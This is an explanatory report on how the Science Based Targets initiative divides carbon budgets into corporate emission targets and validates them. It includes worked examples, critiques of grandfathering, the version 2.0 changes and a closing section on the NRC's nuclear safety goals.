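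Suppose the rest of the sector is one cleaner rival that also makes 10 Mt of steel, emitting 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. The sector's limit for 2030 is 22 Mt of CO2, based on 20 Mt of steel at 1.1 tonnes of CO2 per tonne. Because the sector's total output is flat, the steelmaker can grow only by taking business from its rival. If it could keep its target of 1.56 tonnes per tonne while expanding to 12 Mt of steel, it would emit 18.7 Mt of CO2, and the sector could exceed its limit even with every company on target.

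| Case (Mt of CO2) | Steelmaker | Rival | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 28.0 |
| 2030, constant market shares | 15.6 | 6.4 | 22.0 |
| 2030, steelmaker grows to 12 Mt of steel and rival shrinks to 8 Mt | 15.8 | 6.2 | 22.0 |
| The same shift, with *m* capped at 1 | 15.8 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| The same shift, if both simply cut intensity by 21.4% | 18.9 | 5.0 | 23.9 |

The SDA keeps the sector at 22 Mt whichever company gains customers, but an equal percentage cut in intensity does not, because production moves to the dirtier company. The SBTi also caps *m* at 1 so that a company cannot get an easier target by forecasting slow growth. The cap lowers the shrinking rival's target from 0.77, barely below the 0.8 it already achieves, to 0.64, and the sector's emissions end up slightly below its limit.

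All this assumes that every producer takes part and that the companies' forecasts add up to the sector's. A steelmaker that forecast no growth would receive the target of 1.56. If it then grew to 12 Mt and no one recalculated the target, it could meet that target while emitting about 3 Mt more than the formula would have allowed with a correct forecast.

For purchased goods, the SBTi omits the growth term. A carmaker whose steel carries 2.0 tonnes of emissions per tonne gets a target of 1.56, even if it plans to double its purchases. If it doubles them and meets the target, its emissions from steel rise by 56%. The steel producer's own target, if it has one, may limit those emissions.

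The SBTi's draft gives a cement example in which *d* is 0.667, *p* is 0.813, *m* is 1.00 and *S* is 0.033. Those inputs produce a target of 0.575 and a cut of 18%, but the draft prints 0.613 and 12.5%.

### Linear contraction

Version 2.0 of the standard takes effect in February 2027 and gives companies three options for scope 1. They can reduce total emissions by the same amount each year, set an intensity target, or draw up a plan to retire the equipment that emits.

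The straight line is called linear contraction:

annual cut = (base-year emissions − residual emissions) ÷ (net-zero year − base year)

Residual emissions are those the reference pathway still allows in the net-zero year. If an activity has no pathway that allows any, its residual emissions are zero. A company that emits one million tonnes in 2025 and has no residual allowance must cut 40,000 tonnes a year until 2050, for a total cut of 20% by 2030. A company with several activities calculates each separately and adds the results. In the SBTi's example, a company emits 80 tonnes from cement, falling to 5 by 2050, and 20 tonnes from making machinery, falling to zero by 2040. By 2030 these would fall to 65 and 13.3 tonnes, a combined cut of about 22%. (The draft gives 26.6% because it miscalculates 80 minus 15 as 60.) Cement emissions fall by only 3.75% of their starting level each year because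 the formula doesn't require a minimum annual cut of 4.2%.

The line begins at the company's base-year emissions, so any company can qualify, whatever its emissions record. The November 2025 draft of SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* acknowledges that linear contraction "does not seek to ensure" that a company's emissions up to the target year stay within the pathway's carbon budget, or to correct any excess from before the base year.

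Starting late raises a company's total emissions, even if it still reaches zero in 2050. The one-million-tonne company emits 12.5 million tonnes if it cuts in a straight line from 2025 to zero in 2050. That is close to the 11.9 million tonnes it would get as a proportional share of the 1.7°C budget, so if the whole world followed the same path, it would have roughly an even chance of staying below 1.7°C. If the company instead keeps its emissions flat until 2030 and uses that as its base year, its total rises to 15 million tonnes, though its new target is steeper, at 5% a year. If every emitter waited until 2030, the delay would add about 105 Gt of CO2 and 0.05°C of warming.

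### A cumulative budget for assets

Emissions from heavy industry rarely fall in a straight line. A blast furnace runs for decades, and then its owner relines it, replaces it or shuts it down. For such companies the SBTi offers the asset decarbonization plan, a schedule for retiring or converting each piece of equipment. In one version, the company may choose any schedule that keeps its total emissions within a cumulative budget:

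company budget = sector budget × (company's base-year emissions ÷ sector's base-year emissions)

The sector budget is the sum of the sector's emissions on its reference pathway from the base year to the net-zero year. If no sector pathway exists, the company can calculate its own budget by assuming that its emissions fall in a straight line to net zero. This budget equals its base-year emissions multiplied by half the number of years to net zero. The total planned emissions of the company's assets must not exceed its budget.

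This is the SBTi scope 1 method closest to the logic of the carbon budget, because it limits cumulative emissions. But it does little to constrain emissions in any particular year. The one-million-tonne company has a budget of 12.5 million tonnes, which it could use up by running its assets unchanged until mid-2037 and then closing them all at once. The SBTi confirms that the 2030 figure for assets under such a budget "could be any value" as long as the total stays within the budget.

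In the other version, the SBTi sets dates by which each type of equipment must stop emitting, and an asset retires on that date or at the end of its technical life, whichever comes first. The SBTi gives the example of a steel producer that emits 8.2 Mt a year. Its blast furnaces and related plant emit 7.9 Mt of that and all run past 2030, so the company's 2030 target is a cut of only 1.7%. The plant then closes in stages in 2033, 2038 and 2040. If the replacements emit nothing, the plant emits roughly 87 Mt from 2025 until the last closure, compared with about 99 Mt if its emissions fell in a straight line to zero in 2050. A plan with a negligible-looking target for 2030 can therefore produce lower total emissions than a smooth decline. But an auditor in 2030 would have almost nothing to check, and the company would still have to shut its last furnace five years before the end of the furnace's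 technical life.

The invented steelmaker, with 20 Mt of CO2 in 2025 and constant output, would face these limits for 2030:

| Method | Limit in 2030 | Cut from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute contraction, before April 2026 | 11.6 Mt | 42% |
| Absolute contraction, since April 2026 | 15.8 Mt | 21% |
| Sectoral Decarbonization Approach | 15.6 Mt | 22% |
| Linear contraction to 1 Mt in 2050 | 16.2 Mt | 19% |
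| Asset plan within a cumulative budget | None for the year itself | Depends on the plan |

The SBTi intends linear contraction mainly for services and lighter manufacturing, so its row is included for comparison. Since April 2026, three of the methods have given almost the same result for 2030.

### Grandfathering and its alternatives

They agree partly because all three start from what the company emits now. Allocation in proportion to current emissions is called grandfathering, and under it a company that pollutes twice as much as another may keep doing so until both reach zero. Absolute contraction is pure grandfathering. The SDA makes companies converge on one intensity, but most of the convergence happens late, so current emissions still strongly affect the earlier targets. The table divides the 22 Mt that the two-company steel sector may emit in 2030. It assumes that output stays constant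 and that the rival, which sells more expensive steel, earns 60% of the sector's value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services).

| Allocation rule | Steelmaker | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Current emissions (grandfathering) | 15.7 Mt | 6.3 Mt |
| Sectoral Decarbonization Approach | 15.6 Mt | 6.4 Mt |
| Equal emissions per tonne of steel | 11.0 Mt | 11.0 Mt |
| Value added | 8.8 Mt | 13.2 Mt |
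| Ability to pay (inverse to value added) | 13.2 Mt | 8.8 Mt |

All five rules respect the sector's limit. In 2030 the SDA is almost indistinguishable from grandfathering.

The alternatives also have awkward results. Equal emissions per tonne would require the steelmaker to cut by 45% in five years, while the rival, at 8 Mt today, could increase its emissions by more than a third. Dividing the budget by value added favours profitable companies, while dividing it by ability to pay puts the heaviest burden on them. The Swiss study *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) found the same reversal between sectors, with those of high value added receiving large budgets under the first rule and very small ones under the second. The sectors with the largest impacts exceeded their budgets under every rule, so the choice of rule mattered less for them.

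The choice of allocation rule can greatly change a sector's budget. *Future Life-Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emission Scenarios for the Austrian Building Stock* gives Austria's buildings a 2°C budget of 698 Mt of CO2e under grandfathering. The budget is at most 273 Mt if the country's responsibility for emissions since the Paris Agreement counts against it.

The SBTi originally suggested that companies without a sector pathway use a method based on their economic activity, but later replaced that method with absolute contraction.

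### Whether company targets add up to the global budget

In 2021, *From the Paris Agreement to corporate climate commitments*, by Bjørn, Lloyd and Matthews, compared seven methods for setting company targets, partly because nobody had investigated concerns that some of them might lead to overshooting the temperature goal. According to *Can Science-Based Targets Make the Private Sector Paris-Aligned?*, a review of the evidence, their analysis of the equations identified six principles for dividing up emissions. Each method combined up to four of these principles, and all seven methods relied on grandfathering. The review also cites Faria and Labutong, who found that the choice of emissions scenario can change a company's target as much as the choice of equation.

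The SBTi disputed the study in *Comment on ‘From the Paris Agreement to corporate climate commitments’* (Chang, Farsan and colleagues, 2022), which described the study as suggesting that rules tied to a company's economic growth are equitable and conserve the global budget, unlike absolute contraction. Bjørn, Lloyd and Matthews (2022) responded in the same journal with *Reply to Comment on ‘From the Paris Agreement to corporate climate commitments’*.

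Such a dispute is partly about assumptions. Under absolute contraction, equal percentage cuts reproduce the pathway exactly if every emitter takes part from the same year and no new ones appear. The SDA also needs full participation, along with correct forecasts. Neither method's conditions are met, because participation is voluntary, new companies keep appearing, and companies join in different years.

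Companies may also choose among methods, so they can pick the easiest. In the two-company steel sector, this does little harm if the choice is between the SDA and linear contraction. Both would choose linear contraction, and their combined limit for 2030 would be 22.8 Mt instead of 22 Mt. If both chose asset plans, their emissions in 2030 could still be 28 Mt, and the sector would depend on closures in the following decade.

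In a footnote to the final standard, the SBTi warns that alignment with a pathway is not a "prediction, guarantee, or assurance" that one company's targets will be enough to deliver net zero across a sector or the economy. A validated target is therefore sufficient in a narrower sense than "science-based" suggests. It matches the share that a formula assigns to one company, on the assumption that other companies keep to theirs.

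### The dispute over fairness

*Science-based targets miss the mark* (Reisinger, Cowie and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct attack on these formulas. It argues that they turn grandfathering, a contested way to divide the budget, into a universal principle and present it as science. Almost 90% of the companies with targets aligned to 1.5°C were in North America, Europe and the richer Pacific countries, and less than 1% were in Africa. So most companies using the rule have above-average money, technology and skills, and nearly any other principle of fairness would require them to cut emissions faster than the global average.

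Reisinger and colleagues also conclude that cutting emissions at the global average rate is insufficient for well-resourced companies. Suppose these companies produce half of all emissions and cut them by the required 42%, while the other half of the economy manages only 20%. Total emissions then fall by 31%. To bring the total down by 42%, the well-resourced companies would have to cut theirs by 64%.

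They also think general rules can be too strict. In the IPCC's most ambitious pathways, CO2 reaches net zero around the early 2050s, but all greenhouse gases together do so only around 2070 or later, if at all. Requiring every company to reach net zero for all gases by 2050 is therefore much harder on a dairy business, which emits methane, than on a power company.

The SBTi has partly addressed the first complaint. Version 2.0 accommodates companies in lower-income countries, and it recommends but does not require that companies able to move faster exceed the minimum. In the draft cross-sector pathway, which applies mainly to scope 3, emissions now fall by 53% between 2020 and 2030 in advanced economies and by 37% in the rest of the world. But the models behind these figures mostly minimise cost, and Reisinger and colleagues had already objected that where cuts are cheapest does not determine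 who should be responsible for them.

A more practical defence of grandfathering is that it requires very little information. A validator needs only the company's emissions in one year, and the company has little room to argue that its case is special. Reisinger and colleagues accept that simple rules have this advantage, but would replace them with a wider range of options. Each company would have to disclose and justify its choice, with regular collective reviews. They admit that companies might pick whichever justification allows the weakest target, and that companies would be harder to compare, but they prefer those risks to rules "stacked from the outset to underachieve the collective goal". The change would still be a loss for anyone judging whether a target is sufficient, because a company that can argue for its own benchmark regains some of the freedom that an external benchmark was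 supposed to remove.

Dunning's *Voluntary corporate emissions targets not enough to create real climate action* describes a different problem, which Robiou du Pont, Rogelj and colleagues raised in *Science* in 2024. They argue that targets for established companies often assume each can keep its present share of emissions, which leaves nothing for companies that do not exist yet. Their example is a future maker of better solar panels, whose emissions would have to grow as it expanded.

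The SDA formula has the same flaw in another form. Suppose a new steelmaker produces 0.1 Mt of steel and emits 0.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne, a quarter of the incumbent's 2.0. It plans to grow to 2 Mt by 2030 while the sector's total output stays flat. Its market share would increase twentyfold, so *m* is 0.05 and its target is about 0.12 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. The newcomer would have to get almost to the sector's 2050 level within five years, even though every tonne of steel it took from the incumbent would lower the sector's emissions. The incumbent could still emit 1.56 tonnes per tonne.

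Removing the growth term would help the newcomer, but it would also let the incumbent expand at 1.56. Robiou du Pont and colleagues acknowledge that intensity targets are fairer to new companies but do not cap total emissions. They want governments to take over much of the work, through carbon prices, subsidies for green technology and legal standards that consider what a company makes as well as what it emits. Under a carbon price, the newcomer and the incumbent pay the same for each tonne, and nobody has to decide in advance how many tonnes each deserves.

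## How validators judge a company's target, and where their benchmark fails

The formulas for dividing the carbon budget matter only once a validator applies one to a company. Much of the validator's work is checking that the company has supplied everything the rules require in the right form. Only a few steps test whether the target is sufficient, and in June 2026 the SBTi changed the benchmark it uses in those steps.

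### One target from inventory to published claim

Suppose company B, which promised to cut its emissions by 40% in ten years, goes through validation in 2027 under version 2.0 of the SBTi standard. B is a large company in a high-income country. In 2026 its own boilers and furnaces emitted 1 million tonnes, and its value chain emitted 4 million. The example ignores B's electricity. The last column of the table is an interpretation, because the SBTi does not sort its criteria this way.

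| Step | What the validator checks | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The target covers the right subsidiaries and sites | Completeness |
| Inventory | B counted its emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and had them audited | Completeness |
| Base year | B used the most recent year with full data | Completeness |
| Method | The method is on the SBTi's list and suits B's activities | Completeness |
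| Ambition | The target is at least as strict as the method requires | Sufficiency |
| Value-chain coverage | The target covers every large category of scope 3 | Partly sufficiency |
| Transition plan | The plan contains the required parts | Completeness |
| Publication | B discloses the target, its method and any exclusions | Completeness |

B can enter the process because it does not produce fossil fuels. The SBTi will not validate targets for companies that extract oil, gas or coal until it finishes its methods for them, so some of the companies most closely tied to the problem have no SBTi benchmark.

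The target's boundary normally includes the whole corporate group. A subsidiary that operates as a distinct business may set its own target if it can justify doing so, but an outsider then can't learn anything about the rest of the group from the validation.

B must get at least "limited assurance" on its inventory from an independent auditor, which is a lighter check than a full audit. Neither the SBTi nor the validator verifies the emissions data. If B reported 1.1 million tonnes for 2026 instead of the true one million, its line would start too high, and correct reporting later would show a drop equal to more than two years of required cuts, even if B had done nothing. B must recalculate its base year at the end of the cycle if it finds an error of 5% or more, but an error that nobody finds would go uncorrected.

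The ambition step compares B's target with the formula. Version 2.0 sets targets five years at a time, so B submits the first half of its promise, a cut of 40,000 tonnes a year. A straight line from one million tonnes in 2026 to zero in 2050 requires a cut of about 41,700 tonnes a year, so B fails by about 1,700.

B could pass by promising a slightly larger cut or by switching to an asset plan. Under an asset plan, B would still need a target for cutting emissions over the five years, but it would base the target on its own schedule for replacing equipment, within set milestones or a carbon budget, so the cut could be smaller. B would also have to publish its transition plan at once and add a target for 2050. Even so, a company whose target is insufficient under one method can pass with a slower target under another, without any change in its emissions or in the science.

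Whether a target is sufficient also depends on how much of the value chain it covers, because it doesn't limit the emissions it leaves out. Suppose purchased materials make up 60% of B's scope 3 emissions, customers' use of its products 15%, transport 12%, production of the fuel B burns 6%, and several small categories the other 7%. B must cover every category of 5% or more, but it may leave out fuel production if it is already cutting its energy use. If it leaves out fuel production and the small categories, its target would cover 87% of scope 3 and omit 520,000 tonnes a year.

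For many companies, this rule is stricter than the previous standard, which required near-term targets to cover at least 67% of scope 3 emissions. According to SBTi's *Basis for Conclusions Report* (2026), which explains the choices behind version 2.0, the 5% rule gives average coverage above 90%.

B must also write a board-approved transition plan that lists the actions it will take and what they depend on. The validator confirms that the required parts are there. If B's plan relies on cheap hydrogen in 2030, the validator checks that B disclosed this, but does not judge whether cheap hydrogen is likely to be available then. The SBTi says its check does not endorse a plan's quality or feasibility.

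If B satisfies every criterion, an SBTi-recognised validation body approves the target, and the details go on a public dashboard within six months. For scope 3, B may combine several targets into one headline figure, which can mix emissions it plans to cut with emissions from suppliers that have only set their own targets. B must then describe the total as emissions "reduced or aligned", which a hurried reader could easily read as a cut.

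Version 2.0 adds a check on whether companies meet their targets. Within a year of the end of each five-year cycle, B has to assess its own progress, have an outside auditor check the assessment, and submit it to a validation body for review. Under the earlier versions, the SBTi had no standard way to do this.

### A benchmark without a temperature

The SBTi's mission still refers to international efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century. But the law firm Slaughter and May interprets the new standard as dropping the requirement that companies' targets be consistent with 1.5°C and keeping only the aim of net zero by 2050. The firm thinks this is probably because economies and policies around the world are departing from a 1.5°C pathway.

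The change matters because a net-zero deadline is a much weaker constraint than a temperature limit. Two companies can both reach zero in 2050 after emitting very different totals.

The base year must now be the most recent year with full data, and each new five-year target starts from the latest figures. This keeps the inventory current, but a company that has already cut its emissions benefits only by having less left to cut. A company that has let its emissions rise starts its straight line from a higher point. The final standard leaves the details of the methods to a separate document, and its own description of the straight line specifies only a linear course to residual emissions by 2050 at the latest. Like the November 2025 draft, that description includes no limit on total emissions.

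Four companies that each emit 100 units in 2025 show how far the totals can diverge. These are illustrative sums, not SBTi figures.

| Course of emissions | Total from 2025 to 2050 |
|---|---|
| Straight line to zero from 2025 | 1,250 units |
| Flat until 2030, then a straight line to zero | 1,500 units |
| Half of each promised cut delivered, with a new target every five years | About 1,730 units |
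| Flat until 2045, then a straight line to zero | 2,250 units |

The company that waits until 2030 emits 20% more than the one that starts in 2025, yet both targets conform to the standard when the companies submit them. The late starter had no target before 2030, so it has not missed one.

The third company never reaches zero. It emits 90 units in 2030 instead of 80, resets its baseline to 90, receives a steeper target and again makes only half the required cut. If it does the same in every cycle, it still emits about 25 units in 2050. The SBTi says that higher emissions in such cases lead to steeper cuts in the next cycle. It also plans to set minimum progress criteria, in a manual that accompanies the standard, for companies that want their later targets validated. Those criteria will determine whether a company can act like the second or third company and keep its validation.

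An earlier draft included a method for late starters, called budget-conserving contraction. It adjusted a company's target for its past emissions to keep the company within its allotted budget. If the company in the second row had a budget of 1,250 units from 2025, it would have used 500 by 2030. To emit only the remaining 750 while cutting in a straight line, it would have to reach zero in 2045, with cuts of 6.7 units a year instead of 5.

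The SBTi dropped this budget method after its first public consultation, in which 31% of respondents preferred it and 47% preferred the straight line. Many found it too complex and said that companies often lacked the historical data. The SBTi's analysis also found that a recent base year greatly reduces the difference in ambition between the two methods. This suggests that the choice of method matters little for the targets themselves, but the finding does not account for emissions before the base year, which a budget has to include. The SBTi says it carried the budget idea over into the asset plan, which is optional for companies.

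### What happens if everyone conforms

To test the benchmark, suppose every emitter in the world adopted a straight-line target at the start of 2026 and met it in full. Global CO2 emissions would fall from 42 Gt a year to zero in 2050, for a total of about 500 Gt (42 × 24 ÷ 2), but the remaining budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C is 130 Gt.

Complete success would therefore use nearly four times the 1.5°C budget. To stay within that budget, emissions falling in a straight line would have to reach zero in early 2032. The extra 370 Gt would add about 0.17°C of warming, which is why the same total matches the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.7°C.

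The loss of the 1.5°C wording therefore looks partly like a correction. A validator who certified a straight line from today's emissions to zero in 2050 as consistent with staying below 1.5°C would be making a claim inconsistent with the sum. But the SBTi has not replaced 1.5°C with another temperature, so a reader of a validated target can find the method, the base year and the net-zero date, but not the warming that would follow if everyone did the same.

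### Other parts of the benchmark that moved

Version 2.0 makes net-zero targets optional. Companies could already avoid setting one by using a separate set of near-term criteria, and version 2.0 merges the two routes. Any company that chooses an intensity target or an asset plan for its scope 1 emissions must still set a scope 1 target for 2050 or earlier.

The SBTi also considered making every company state publicly that it aimed for net zero, and 86% of respondents in the second consultation supported disclosure. It replaced the proposed requirement with board approval. Its lawyers had warned that a public ambition without a plan could expose companies to greenwashing claims.

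Companies now pursue their targets on a "best-efforts" basis. They have to use every means within their control, report any obstacles and explain how they are addressing them. A company that does this can stay in the programme even if it misses its target. The rule doesn't change what counts as a sufficient target, but it loosens the test of whether a company has met its target by giving more weight to effort and less to tonnes of emissions. The SBTi also replaced the word "performance" with "progress" across the standard, partly because "performance" can imply a definitive judgement on what a company achieved.

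At least one change made the benchmark stricter. The old standard let companies meet scope 3 targets by cutting emissions per unit of economic value or physical output by 7% a year. SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026) records that SBTi removed these methods because no science-based reference pathway existed for either measure. A 7% annual cut lowers emissions per unit by 30% over five years, but if the company's output grows by 10% a year, its total emissions still rise by 12%. Any company that grew faster than about 7.5% a year could meet the target while emitting more each year.

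For some years, validators approved targets as science-based using a benchmark figure that was not based on any emissions pathway. This weakens the case for treating validation as pure measurement, although the SBTi found and fixed the problem itself.

The rules for electricity now let a company set a target for the share of its power that comes from low-carbon sources, but they require a large company whose electricity use will grow by more than 20% a year to set an emissions target. A company whose electricity use grows by 20% a year could raise its low-carbon share from 50% to 75% in five years and still use 24% more high-carbon power than before.

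Drafts of the standard would also have required large electricity users to match their consumption with low-carbon power hour by hour, starting with half of their consumption in 2030. Under annual matching, a factory that runs day and night can buy enough solar power to equal its yearly consumption and report 100% low-carbon power, though the panels cover only about half of its hours. The final version requires large users to report the hourly figure but lets them use the annual figure to meet their targets.

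### The case for flexibility

The SBTi's chair, Francesco Starace, argues in his foreword to the standard that making commitments has proved easier than delivering them. Companies set targets in good faith, then found that they depended on suppliers they didn't control, technologies not yet available at scale and equipment whose replacement dates didn't match the targets. In his view, pretending that companies control everything helps nobody. S&P Global (2026) reported that the SBTi's chief technical officer, Alberto Carrillo Pineda, similarly said the update was meant to move companies from setting targets towards carrying them out.

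A stricter standard may also drive companies away, because the scheme is voluntary. When the SBTi asked companies about a proposal to require them to support carbon removal from 2030, 45% said it would reduce their interest or readiness or deter them from validation. The SBTi moved the requirement to 2035.

Suppose there are 2,000 equally large companies. Under a strict standard, half of them join and cut emissions by 6% a year while the rest do nothing, so the average cut is 3%. Under a looser standard, all of them join and cut 4%, which does more for the climate. But if the companies that stayed out of the strict standard would have cut 3% a year anyway, the average cut under it is 4.5%, more than under the looser one. The argument for flexibility therefore depends on what reluctant companies would do without validation, and a survey of those companies is weak evidence about that.

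People usually take validation to mean that each target is sufficient. Even where the argument succeeds, it supports only a claim about the programme's total effect.

The companies that the SBTi assesses also had a large part in the consultation. Industry supplied 75% of survey responses in both rounds, and 93% of respondents in the first round and 86% in the second were in high-income countries. The SBTi did not simply follow the majority, as its retreat from the public net-zero statement shows, and its technical council and board approved the final text. Still, an external benchmark is supposed to come from someone other than the companies being judged. On several points, including the budget method and hourly matching, the SBTi cited objections about cost and practicality as reasons for choosing the easier rule.

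The technical question of hourly matching is also disputed. The SBTi reports concerns that the requirement could undermine long-term contracts to buy power from new wind and solar farms, which have been an important source of investment. It has called for more evidence. NewClimate Institute, a research organisation that monitors corporate climate claims, regards the science as clear and calls the decision a missed opportunity.

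### One validation for very different targets

In their review for NewClimate, *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, Hans and Mooldijk (2026) praise the standard as a mature framework and welcome its transition plans. Their main complaint is that companies in the same industry can now choose such different kinds of target that outsiders will struggle to compare them.

A company's value-chain target may be to cut emissions, to buy more low-carbon materials, or to raise the share of its direct suppliers that have science-based targets or are making progress on them. Company B could meet the last kind of target before its suppliers' emissions had fallen at all. Hans and Mooldijk know of little evidence that such targets work. They also point to an exception for emissions from customers' use of a product, often the largest source for companies that make machines or vehicles. If a company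 shows that none of the usual options reasonably fits, it may apply to replace the five-year target for those emissions with a long-term target and a plan with milestones.

The SBTi had the same difficulty when it proposed special recognition for companies that delivered at least 90% of all their targets. It later dropped the figure because the targets were too varied for a single benchmark of achievement.

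Hans and Mooldijk illustrate the risk with two clothing companies, H&M Group and the ultra-fast fashion company Shein, whose targets were validated under the previous standard. Shein's 2030 and 2050 targets carry the 1.5°C label.

| | H&M Group | Shein |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 target | Cut emissions by 56% | Allows emissions to more than double from their 2021 level |
| Commitment to 100% renewable electricity | Across its whole supply chain | In its own operations only |

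Shein's value chain accounts for 95% of its emissions, so its electricity commitment leaves out nearly all of them. The two companies' 2030 targets may not be directly comparable, because the review measures Shein's against 2021 and does not state the base year for H&M's. Comparing them still shows how much earlier growth a base year can hide. If a company's emissions grow from 100 units to 300 before its base year and it then promises a 30% cut, it can meet its target while emitting 210 units, more than twice the earlier level.

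The example comes from the old standard, so version 2.0 may not produce the same result. It does show that validation confirms only that a company met the minimum, not how far it exceeded it. Requiring the most recent base year could make such cases more common among fast-growing companies, although removing the 7% methods eliminates one way for growth to go untested.

Hans and Mooldijk fear that the SBTi will become a campaign to mobilise as many companies as possible and will no longer distinguish the leaders. They suggest a higher "Gold" validation, or stricter standards for each industry. A second grade would restore some of the information about which companies lead, without driving away those that can manage only the minimum. Meanwhile, companies may keep using version 1 of the standard until the end of 2027, or until 31 January 2028 according to the SBTi's document on the changes,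 so the dashboard will list targets approved under two benchmarks.

The rules on how companies may meet their targets are also unsettled. A company that cannot cut an emission at its source may sometimes act elsewhere in the same system or industry, for example by buying certificates for low-carbon steel that someone else uses. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, sees this as a significant opportunity to cut emissions in some supply chains. Slaughter and May reads the standard as assessing progress only on the company's physical emissions. The SBTi itself is less definite. It allows some projects outside the physical inventory to support progress, but says it still has to work out how they will count. Until it does, two assessors could disagree about whether the same company had met its target.

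### How much of the benchmark is science

The legal scholar Orian Peer, in *Corporate Climate Targets* (2025), compares the SBTi to the lawmakers of a new country. A committee of experts works out how much tax revenue the country needs, and nobody disputes the figure. A second committee then writes the tax code, deciding whether to tax income, property or sales, and what share the rich should pay. The second committee could truthfully say its code is based on the experts' work, but this would give its political choices an authority that belongs only to the revenue figure.

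In the comparison, the IPCC is the expert committee that supplies the global budget, and the SBTi writes the tax code that divides it among companies. Orian Peer objects that the SBTi's targets have more legitimacy than their origins justify, and that people could reasonably see several of its choices as too generous to companies. Peer does not accuse the SBTi of falsely claiming to deduce its targets from science.

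Those choices matter well beyond a voluntary scheme. By late 2023, companies that had committed to SBTi targets represented 39% of the value of the world's listed companies. In 2022 the Biden administration proposed requiring major federal contractors to have validated targets.

The argument also changes what a critic has to prove in court. Someone who wants to challenge a validated target as misleading might try to show that it conflicts with climate science, but if science does not determine a company's share, there is often nothing for the target to conflict with. Orian Peer distinguishes four possible complaints:

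- The company broke the SBTi's own rules, and so made its target weaker than it appears.
- The target follows the rules, but consumers think it promises more than it does.
- The method behind the target is in direct tension with the science.
- The term "science-based" itself exaggerates the part that science played.

Orian Peer thinks the complaint about consumers is often easier to win than the one about science, because surveys can show what people believe a target means. The complaint about the term "science-based" would probably be the hardest to win, since the issues are too technical for most consumers to have a clear view. A company could therefore correctly argue in court that its target fully complies with the SBTi's rules, without anyone raising whether the target was sufficient.

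## How nuclear power and aviation turn tolerable risk into design limits

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation also hold companies to an outside standard, but they measure risk instead of emissions. They start from a probability of death or disaster they think the public should tolerate, and derive from it limits that engineers can check a design against.

### From a neighbour's risk of death to limits on a reactor

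American law requires reactors to give the public "adequate protection" and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses them, to decide what that means. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts how the agency put numbers on that standard. For two decades regulators relied on cautious engineering rules and did not estimate the remaining risk, because no method for doing so existed until 1975. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee of reactor experts urged the agency to set numerical goals, and proposed a first set in 1980.

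In 1986, after public comment and a two-year trial, the NRC adopted two numerical goals for people who live near a plant:

- For the average person within one mile, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

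Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these goals into 5 deaths per 10 million people a year and 2 per million. These figures imply background risks of about 1 in 2,000 for accidents and 1 in 500 for cancer. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, notes that the background risks come from 1980s US data and that nobody has updated them.

The 0.1% figure is a judgement. The NRC thought it low enough that people near a plant would have "no special concern", but added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Many in the industry had wanted 1%. Other proposals from the period varied much more widely. An industry association suggested limiting a neighbour's risk of death to 1 in 100,000 a year, while an expert at the utilities' research institute proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 and a design target of 1 in 100 million.

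Engineers can't design a valve to a cancer rate, so the NRC also needed limits on events inside the plant.

| Event | Limit for one reactor, per year | Origin of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt death of an average person within a mile | 5 in 10 million | 0.1% of the background risk |
| Large early release: radioactive material escapes before the neighbours can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 | NRC staff worked back from the prompt-death goal in 1997 |
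| Core damage: the fuel loses its cooling and may melt | 1 in 10,000 | The advisory committee proposed it in 1980, and the NRC accepted it as a benchmark in 1990 |

Only the release limit follows from the health goals. If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years, a plant still meets the prompt-death goal as long as the release kills, on average, no more than 1 in 20 of the people within a mile. NRC staff used existing risk studies to choose a limit that would meet the goal without being needlessly strict.

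The core damage limit is older than the goals and has a different justification. The industry association, which also proposed a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than once every several decades across all American reactors. With 100 reactors, that limit means one such accident a century. The NRC left the figure out of its 1986 policy but brought it back four years later. The figure is consistent with the release limit if the containment, the strong building around the reactor, fails in no more than one in ten core-damage accidents. The NRC came to use that ratio as a benchmark too. Limiting both core damage and releases stops a company from relying on a sturdy building to make up for an unreliable cooling system.

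The NRC's 1986 policy also suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. This was the NRC's least successful number. It came from neither kind of reasoning, and the policy didn't define "large release". Staff spent years looking for a definition before concluding in 1993 that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve. The NRC then let them stop looking.

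The NRC has refused to make the American limits licensing standards because risk estimates are too uncertain. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares safety regimes to draw lessons for AI, nevertheless describes the limits as requirements that operators must meet. An operator complies by following the detailed regulations, and the advisory committee argued that the NRC should judge those regulations by whether plants built under them meet the safety goals. Under this approach, regulators check whether each plant follows the regulations and judge from plants as a class whether the regulations are sufficient.

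The limits still affect individual plants. If a plant exceeds the core damage or release limit, the NRC expects its operator to propose only licence changes that lower the plant's risk or leave it the same. The NRC also uses the core damage figure when deciding whether a costly improvement to existing plants is worth ordering.

For new reactors, the industry chose a core damage target of 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times stricter than the benchmark of 1 in 10,000. The NRC praised the target but declined to require it. Zamalloa-Chion lists the stricter figure for France, Finland, Canada and Russia, and the American benchmark for Japan.

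### How a fault tree produces a number

Probabilistic risk assessment uses the failure rates of a system's parts to estimate how often a serious accident will happen. Analysts list the events that could start an accident and the safety systems that would then have to fail. They use a fault tree to work backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Suppose a reactor needs electricity to pump cooling water. If it loses grid power, either of two diesel generators can run the pumps.

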